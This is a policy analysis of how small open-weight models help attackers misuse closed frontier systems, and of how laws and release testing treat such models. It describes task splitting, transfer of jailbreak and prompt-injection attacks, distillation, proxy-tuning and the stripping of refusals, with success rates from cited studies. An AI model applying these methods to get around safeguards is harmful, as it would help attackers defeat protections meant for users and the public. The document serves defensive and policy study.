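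Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attackers who used Claude for work ranging from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. They had little need for a weaker model. But Anthropic found no hacking with its more heavily safeguarded Fable and Mythos models. If those safeguards continue to hold, attackers who want help from the strongest models will have more reason to ask only for the harmless parts of a task and do the rest elsewhere.

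## Whether one more small release changes anything

Task splitting requires a weak model that will do the openly harmful part, but rarely a particular one. Premise 4, that the result exceeds what was possible without this release, is false whenever an older model would have worked as well.

### The replaceability objection

Thousands of small models are already public, many of them without refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with their safety training deliberately removed, all published on the hosting site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Including compressed copies, merged models and a few harmful data sets, the total is 12,360 entries. About 41% have 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and gaming graphics cards.

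The supply of models with their refusals removed is also growing quickly. In late 2025 an automated tool let people remove refusals with a single command, and output rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338. Users don't need to run such a tool themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish it for everyone else. A developer who withholds a new small model therefore removes only one of a great many options.

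The objection also applies to the other routes. Someone who wants a surrogate can keep using Llama 3.1 8B. Kaunismaa and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker using distillation might gain more from a newer closed teacher than from a new student. Pairs of tuned and untuned models for proxy-tuning are also common. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, recorded 42.9 million downloads of the tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B and 21.1 million of the untuned version by May 2026. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 68.6 million and 52.4 million.

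### The objection in numbers

The code experiment by Jones and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on what is already public. Suppose an attacker has Claude 3 Opus as the strong model and always uses the best pair available. The marginal uplift from a new small model is then:

$$\max(0,\; s_{\text{new pair}} - s_{\text{best existing pair}})$$

Here $s$ is a pair's success rate.

| Already public | New release | Success before | Success after | Marginal uplift |
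|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0 points |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 10.0% | 49.7% | 39.7 points |
| Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 49.7% | 7.0 points |

The first two rows involve the same models in a different order. Mistral 7B succeeded 24.3% of the time alone, so only part of the 39.7-point gain comes from combining models. An attacker using Llama 2 7B with Opus could gain 14.3 points by switching to Mistral alone. The other 25.4 points require both Mistral and Opus, so Mistral's developer would miss them by testing only Mistral.

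The third row is closer to what happened, since Meta had released Llama 2 in all three sizes before Mistral 7B came out. Each success rate in that row has a standard error of 2.9 points, so chance could account for much of the 7-point gain. But Llama 2 70B needs far more expensive equipment than Mistral 7B, so the second row is still the right comparison for someone with one gaming graphics card. A small release can therefore help that person even if it adds little for a group that can afford to run the larger model.

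The calculation also assumes that attackers know which pair is best, but many people seem to choose what is convenient. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. One family of models powered 30% of the applications, mainly because a popular download service offered it by default. New applications became more common as models became easier to install, before the number of models surged. A weaker release could therefore add to the risk if it is easier to use, and a stronger one might add little if people keep using the models they know.

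Attackers might also try several pairs. If the pairs failed independently, someone who tried Llama 2 7B whenever Mistral failed would succeed 54.7% of the time, 5 points more than with Mistral alone. They would have to recognise a failed attempt to benefit, which even some of the researchers found hard.

Which open-weight model helps most also depends on the task. Mixtral did worse than Mistral 7B in the code experiment but much better on hacking scripts, so a developer who judged Mixtral replaceable from the code experiment would have been wrong about hacking scripts.

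### Relatives of closed models

A new small model may be harder to replace if it resembles a closed system more closely than older models do. Companies that publish some models and keep others closed seem most likely to release one. According to *gpt oss*, OpenAI's description of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, both models use an extended version of the vocabulary used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous material from the training data. Both models exceed the 10-billion-parameter limit for a small model, but they are a well-documented case.

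The shared vocabulary matters little for steering, because the most capable OpenAI models don't return the scores that steering requires. The attacks that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed on gpt-oss-120b also showed no clear advantage against other OpenAI models, since they worked no better on GPT-5 than on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They worked more often on GPT-4o mini, but that model is older and weaker, so its resemblance to gpt-oss-120b may not be the reason.

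One test did find that attacks developed on a small model worked much better on other models in the same family than on models outside it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used Qwen3 4B to develop attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. The attacks that worked on Qwen3 4B succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time on most of the other Qwen models tested, and slightly less often on a reasoning version with 235 billion parameters. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 235-billion-parameter model is itself open-weight, so attackers can study it directly. But if a developer kept the large model closed and published the small one, this result suggests that the small one could be unusually useful for developing attacks on the large one.

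Attacks don't necessarily transfer well between models in the same family, though. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks developed on one generation of Google's open-weight Gemma models produced harmful answers on other generations only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, compared with 12.3% to 33.7% on the generation they were developed on. They avoided a refusal much more often, in up to 52% of attempts. The first version of the study counted those cases as successful transfer, which made the family connection look far stronger. Nobody appears to have published a test of attacks developed on Gemma against Gemini, so the risk of transfer between them is unknown.

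Training on a closed model's answers may matter more than having the same developer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), another version of Angell and colleagues' study, reports that a student's similarity to its teacher rises sharply early in distillation and then levels off. A small model distilled from a closed one before release might therefore be a good surrogate immediately. But an attacker could get a similar result by distilling an older small model, so the new release would mostly save them work and reduce the suspicious traffic they send.

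### Unusually good helpers and new kinds of model

A release can also be hard to replace because it is unusually good for its size. Parameter counts don't reveal this, as Mistral 7B's lead over Llama 2 70B shows, and general test scores may not either. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* compared models on several security tasks and found that the ranking changed completely from task to task. To find out, a developer would have to test the new model as a helper or student and compare it with the best alternatives.

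Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with competing models including DeepSeek R1, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. In external biology tests, these versions scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI hadn't given the competing models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerated gpt-oss-120b's lead. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and the findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

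The comparison also included a version of the closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI used its scores as an upper estimate of what people could already get from o3 through jailbreaks or task splitting. That is a sensible baseline for gpt-oss-120b alone, but it can't measure how much better task splitting would work with gpt-oss-120b as the weaker partner.

The first open model of a new kind has no substitute. Image generators are the clearest precedent. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues warn that such material may overwhelm the police resources available to deal with it. This harm doesn't depend on a closed system, so it is only indirect evidence about the misuse of closed systems, but it shows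 how much a new kind of open model can change.

Image encoders are a closer match. Nie and colleagues' image attacks used three public versions of CLIP, and adding a fourth barely helped. An attacker would gain a great deal from the first few encoders but little from another after the third.

### How the additions accumulate

Small increases can still add up to a large one. Suppose the open-weight models in the code experiment had been released one at a time, with Opus already available.

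| Order of release | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest helper first | 4.0 | 6.0 | 32.7 | 7.0 | 49.7 points |
| Strongest helper first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49.7 | 49.7 points |

The total is the same in both cases, but the order determines which developer appears responsible. Adding Mixtral at the end would contribute nothing.

This table again assumes that attackers use only the best pair, which may understate the effect of variety. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (Xiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded against at least one model for 75.0% of requests, compared with 46.2% for the most vulnerable model alone. The gain was much smaller in a separate test on two closely related models. A hundred near-copies of one small model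 should therefore add less risk than a hundred different ones.

Releases of large open-weight models also reduce what each new small model can add. AISI found that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and anyone who can rent enough computing power can use one as the compliant partner. Small models remain more useful mainly to people who need to work cheaply, privately or offline.

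The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the gradual accumulation of risk to the "boiling frog" and argues that companies or regulators should set a tolerable level of total risk before they assess marginal risk. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should release. But they also recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier, and those measures don't make anyone clearly responsible for checking the combined effect of many small releases.

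Developers of closed systems are better placed to check for dangerous combinations. All five open-weight models in the code experiment were public before Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. The best of them succeeded 25.3% of the time alone, and combining one with Opus raised the maximum to 49.7%. If no other closed model could have replaced Opus, then releasing Opus made the difference. But it was probably replaceable, since the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku reached 42.0% with Mistral 7B. Jones and colleagues warn that even a perfectly behaved model may carry a large marginal risk, and they recommend that developers keep testing for dangerous combinations as new models appear. A company that finds one can still change its service, unlike the small model's developer.

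Hosting sites can also limit how many uncensored models are available. At least 1,055 accounts had produced uncensored models by March 2026, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that ordinary users can easily run. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from hosting sites as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but not for motivated ones. Blocking whole accounts would also affect legitimate users. Uncensored models were only a small part of what one of the three accounts published, so banning it would have removed thousands of ordinary models.

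### What defenders and researchers gain

If an attacker could use an older model instead of a new one, most hospitals, schools and programmers could too. A developer who counts only the marginal risk of a release should also count only its marginal benefit, which may be small for another general-purpose chat model.

The case for releasing specialised defensive tools is stronger. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size. A small organisation could run it without sending its users' messages to another company. But attackers can also download it and practise evading it in private. Widely available filters missed most of Nahin and colleagues'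 attacks, so an open classifier is better as one layer of protection than as the only one.

Cheap models can also help people find flaws in their own software. AISLE, a security company, took flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Claude Mythos, isolated the code containing them, and gave it to eight inexpensive open-weight models. All eight detected the main flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model used 3.6 billion parameters for each token, but models of this type can have several times as many in total, so it may not count as small here.

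The first test was much easier than searching a whole program. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *are mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*, also points out that AISLE didn't ask the models to build working attacks. In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, AISLE ran models across an entire codebase without selecting the relevant code in advance. The models repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw, and new ones that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE then published its search tool. These results are good evidence that volunteers could check their own code without access to Mythos, but criminals can run the same search.

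Whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly defenders can respond. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive argues that such systems can stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware group can.

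The benefit to research is easier to demonstrate. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as a hidden procedure that may include several models and processing before and after them. A researcher who gets a surprising answer can't tell which part produced it. With open weights, researchers can compute the model's full output probabilities for any input and repeat the experiment on the same model years later. Without open weights, Liu and colleagues couldn't have run their main proxy-tuning experiments, and Angell and colleagues couldn't have compared the internal representations of 20 models. But replication depends mostly on keeping old models available. A new release helps research most when it has something the old ones lack, such as a new form of safety training.

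Finding a flaw in an open model doesn't always help its defenders. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr et al., 2026) argues that openness can favour attackers because developers have no cheap and reliable way to patch a language model. A lasting repair would probably require retraining. The paper adds that better techniques could change this assessment. Its argument applies to flaws in the open model itself, but when a small model finds a flaw in FreeBSD, the maintainers can fix it with an ordinary software update.

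## How release decisions treat small models

Laws in the EU, California and New York treat small models as low risk. They identify the powerful AI models they regulate mainly by the computing power used to train them, and small models fall far below the thresholds for the strictest duties.

### Training compute as a dividing line

These laws count the arithmetic operations a computer performs during training. A common estimate is:

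$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

| Rule | Limit in operations | Tokens an 8-billion-parameter model would need to reach it | Llama 3.1 8B as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidance on what counts as a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 2.1 trillion | 720% |
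| EU AI Act, presumption of "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 208 trillion | 7% |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 2,083 trillion | 0.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B therefore counts as a general-purpose model in the EU, but that brings few duties. Under the AI Act, a developer that publishes such a model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the exemption ends, and the developer must also test the model, including against attacks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ limit, even a small one, as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough or has enough users.

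The state laws have higher limits. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Those with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing a short report on each new frontier model and reporting serious safety incidents. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two limits.

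Neither California nor New York exempts models just because their weights are open. Both laws define "deploying" a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing a frontier model's weights would count as deploying it. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, but California has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

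Neither state law covers small models, even those that help people misuse closed systems. Mistral 7B was the best helper in Jones and colleagues' code experiment, and Llama 3.1 8B was the best surrogate in Nahin and colleagues' attack tests. Computation used for fine-tuning counts towards the limit, but removing a small model's refusals takes so little that the altered version would also be exempt.

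The laws do partly cover combinations of models, through their provisions on frontier models. Both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" is excluded only if the frontier model did not materially contribute. A closed system's developer may therefore have to consider what the system could do together with a small open-weight model.

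It is uncertain how far this applies to task splitting, in which the closed system supplies only the harmless parts of a task. The laws exclude information that is already public in a similar form elsewhere, so a company could argue that its model gave a user nothing more than ordinary chemistry.

### The distillation clause that New York dropped

According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the first version of the RAISE Act went further, covering models trained through "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. This applied regardless of the distilled model's size.

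Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the earlier article and replaces it with text that has no distillation clause.

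A distilled model is now covered only if it passes the 10²⁶ limit itself. The count includes computation for the original training run and for any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier model's training would therefore seem to count if a company cut down that model's weights to make a small one, but apparently not if the company trained a new small model on the frontier model's answers. The EU's approach is between the two, because a recital to the AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but not the computation used to train the model that produced the data.

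The dropped clause might not have caught many small models. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 8B took 1.46 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $2.9 million, well below the $5 million limit. An elicitation attack, which trains an existing model on a few thousand answers, would cost far less. The clause would mainly have affected larger distilled models and unusually expensive small ones.

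### Why lawmakers chose thresholds

California's legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A compute limit does this well. At the price and efficiency assumed for Llama 3.1 8B, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $400 million, and a company with that training budget can usually afford to write a safety framework. A university group or start-up with an 8-billion-parameter model may have no lawyers or safety staff.

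Compute limits also let developers know before training whether the law will apply, because they plan their computing budgets in advance. A limit based on dangerous ability would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but developers could apply it only after training, and the result would depend on the test and the grader. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment, for example, the student model's score depended heavily on the grading method.

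From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, considering whether developers can tell early on if they are covered and whether outsiders can check. But the law directs the department to keep the focus on frontier models, so these reviews are unlikely to extend the law to small models. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require further legislation.

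The main weakness of a compute limit is that it measures only the compute used to train a model. That is a fair guide to what the model can do alone, although distillation makes it less reliable by letting a small model learn from a teacher trained with far more compute. But it doesn't reliably show how much a model adds to a closed system. In the code experiment, Mistral 7B did better than the much larger Llama 2 70B.

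### US policy on open weights

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a review of powerful models with public weights. His order excluded small models by defining powerful ones as having at least tens of billions of parameters. However, it set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, 10²³ training operations instead of 10²⁶. A rule can therefore cover smaller models in a field that policymakers consider especially dangerous.

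The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the review in July 2024. It assessed marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged the development of open models.

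The White House has since created a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release, but it reportedly exempts open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on leading products from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), open-weight models that are exempt at first might face review later if they become much more capable.

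These details are hard to confirm because the White House completed the framework in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models it covered. If the reports are right, federal testing would cover the closed model in a dangerous combination but not the open one.

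Congress has focused on where open models come from. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees released a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They warn that the safeguards on a new model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) can be removed with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also argue that the US lacks an open-weight alternative that is competitive on price and performance.

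The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The committees had also examined whether American companies were being forced to choose between expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

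The Department of Homeland Security had already banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies in October, according to the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

These measures may protect the organisations that use the models, but they do little to stop someone from using a small model to misuse a closed system. A ban on federal use doesn't prevent an attacker from downloading a model. The developer's nationality doesn't matter much for this kind of misuse, since the open-weight text models in Jones and colleagues' code experiment were all American or French. An American open-weight initiative could increase the supply of small models available for such misuse, although better safety testing might offset some of that.

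Support for open models is broad. In July, 25 companies signed a letter defending open weights, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). In December, a software trade group asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the US should make safer open models a national priority. A safe harbor could be conditional on testing, which would give developers a reason to test their models where no law requires it.

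### How developers test before an open release

Ordinary safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Such tests are of little use for an open-weight model because users can remove the refusals. In its 2025 study of gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to estimate what the model could do after a capable attacker had altered it.

The researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing. They then trained it on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises that required finding and exploiting software flaws. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method and recommended changes, many of which OpenAI adopted.

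The altered gpt-oss-120b generally did worse than the closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology and hacking. The open model was therefore unlikely to reach that level on its own. OpenAI treated both this and the model's small lead over other open models in biology as support for releasing the weights.

This was a demanding test of the model alone, and a small developer would struggle to repeat it because it required skilled staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI also did the worst-case training on the larger of its two models. That is reasonable for testing standalone ability, since gpt-oss-20b is weaker, but it doesn't show which model would be the better surrogate or helper. In both attack transfer and task splitting, a smaller model was sometimes more useful than a larger one.

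Some of the most prominent testing in 2026 took place after the weights were public. The House chairs cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. They also cite a US government assessment that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. Such tests can warn defenders, but they come too late to inform the decision to release the weights.

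Casper and colleagues list better testing of models under tampering among the field's unsolved problems. They point out that developers' documentation often omits basic facts, such as how much training data was filtered out, so outsiders have trouble comparing different models' protections.

None of this tests small open-weight models in combination with closed frontier models. OpenAI measured gpt-oss and o3 separately, then compared their scores. To test them together, it could have split tasks between them or trained gpt-oss on o3's harmless answers. Neither state law requires such a test for a small model. Some developers may run combination tests without publishing the results, but the best public evidence comes from independent researchers such as Jones et al. and Brown et al.

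### Five options and the routes they affect

Governments and developers could respond in several ways, and most of the options would affect only some of the routes.

| Option | Routes it would mainly affect |
|---|---|
| Test new open models together with current closed systems | Attack transfer, distillation and task splitting |
| Retest when stronger closed models appear | Distillation and task splitting |
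| Delay or withhold particular versions | Proxy-tuning and other guided decoding; attack transfer |
| Make closed providers responsible, through access limits and identity checks | All five, but task splitting least |
| Leave small releases alone and monitor | None directly |

Testing new models in combination with closed systems is the only option that measures how much they help people misuse those systems before anyone can download the weights. Developers can do this with existing methods, since Jones and colleagues graded 12,000 outputs automatically. A developer could start with a few tasks and the strongest closed system it can access.

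However, the number of pairs to test grows quickly, since ten small models and five closed systems make 50 pairs for every task. Testing may also break a closed provider's rules, so the provider might suspend the developer's account unless the two had an agreement. A start-up whose model closely resembles a hundred others would probably spend scarce money to find that nothing has changed. A sensible rule might therefore apply only to models that are unusually good for their size, distilled from a closed system, or the first of a new kind.

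The argument for retesting small models after release is that distillation from a newer teacher can greatly improve the same student, and a test at release would miss that gain. But the open model's developer can't withdraw the weights, so it could use a worrying result only to guide later releases. The company releasing the stronger closed model is better placed to run the test because it can still change its service.

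A developer could also publish only some versions of a model. Withholding the untuned version would deny attackers a ready-made pair for proxy-tuning and block the attack that reverses safety training by comparing the tuned and untuned versions. The protection would be weak, because attackers can create a second version by fine-tuning the one they have, or use an older pair, even one from a different developer. Researchers would also lose one of their most useful tools for studying what training does.

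The case for delaying a release is stronger. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and adjusts its plans before publishing the weights. A company that found its small model to be a good surrogate for its own closed system could use the delay to strengthen that system. But a developer will learn little from watching customers use a hosted model about what people will do with it in private, and a small developer may be unable to afford hosting.

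A large practical advantage of making closed providers responsible is that they can act after a small model is released. If a provider stops returning log-probabilities, steering with any small model becomes harder, including the thousands already public. Identity checks could also make distillation harder, whichever student model the attacker chooses.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, warns that a model distilled from a closed one may keep strong coding skills while learning little of its safety training. It also explains why access limits have gaps. Even if a company hides its model's reasoning, people may still learn about it by asking the model to criticise someone else's reasoning or explain how it grades an answer. Providers have trouble telling these people from ordinary researchers, who make the same requests.

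Identity checks and limits on harmless questions mostly burden ordinary users and do little to prevent task splitting. A legal duty could also give the largest companies, which can afford compliance staff, an advantage over smaller competitors that sell closed models.

Leaving small releases alone takes the least effort, and it is easiest to justify for a typical new model, because an attacker could use an older one instead. It preserves the benefits of open weights and lets governments use their limited testing capacity on more capable models. NTIA gave similar advice in 2024, when it recommended watching for evidence before restricting anything.

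Monitoring only works if someone is responsible for it and can get the evidence. A person running a small model at home leaves no record with its developer. California encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving models below its frontier threshold. By the time a pattern of misuse became clear, the developer could not recall the weights. A government institute could run an annual test comparing the best current combination of small open model and closed frontier system with a fixed earlier baseline. This would catch a gradual rise in what such combinations can do, at modest cost and without placing any duty on small developers.

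### A worked decision on an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a company that sells a closed frontier system plans to release a small model with 8 billion parameters, in both untuned and tuned versions. It trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, including many of the closed system's answers. The training used less than 1% of the compute that California and New York laws require for a model to count as frontier. Those laws regulate the company's frontier models, so they don't cover this one, whatever the company's revenue.

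Worst-case fine-tuning shows that the model is poor at dangerous tasks by itself. Under current practice, that would normally be enough to release it. The company then runs three more tests on the model and on the best small model already public, and compares the results. All these figures are invented.

| Test | Best existing small model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding tasks completed when split with the strongest closed system | 40% | 42% |
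| Attacks developed on the small model that also work on the company's closed system | 6% | 19% |
| Performance gap recovered after training on the closed system's harmless answers | 25% | 27% |

The 2-point lead in the first result is no reason for concern. With 300 tasks per model, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a lead that small could easily be chance. But a test of this size would reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. To detect a 5-point difference four times out of five, the company would need roughly 1,500 tasks per model. It should therefore decide how large an increase would matter before choosing the size of the test.

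The second result would change the decision. If the company tried 300 attacks from each model, a 13-point difference would be almost five times its standard error. The difference is probably because the new model learned from the closed system and now resembles it. The company should postpone the release, train its closed system to resist these attacks, and then use the small model to search for new ones. If the new attacks succeed only about as often as those from existing small models, the company could publish the weights. If the new attacks still succeed much more often, it should withhold this model and perhaps train a replacement without the closed system's answers.

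An unrelated developer with the same result could warn the closed system's provider and wait a few months, but it couldn't make the provider act. The developer would then have to decide whether the model's benefits justified publishing a known weakness in someone else's product.

The third result could change the decision only if the score has crossed a level at which the instructions start to work in practice. A 2-point gain could matter at that level, and the company would need experts to examine the answers.

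A higher success rate would matter more for some harms than for others. If task splitting had succeeded 60% of the time instead of 42% on tasks that could lead to mass casualties, the company should withhold the model, because a provider couldn't block the harmless requests without refusing ordinary users too. The same 20-point gain over existing models in writing phishing emails would be a weaker reason to withhold it, because small models can already do much of that work alone. If a large open-weight model already reached 60%, the new release would add little for well-funded attackers, but it could still help people who can't afford to run the large one.

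Changes after the release could also raise the risk without meaning that the original decision was wrong. Suppose a new closed system comes out a year later, and the success rate for split tasks rises to 70% with this small model and 69% with the older one. Recalling the small model would achieve almost nothing, even if it were possible. The new closed system accounts for nearly all of the increase, and only its provider can still reduce the risk.
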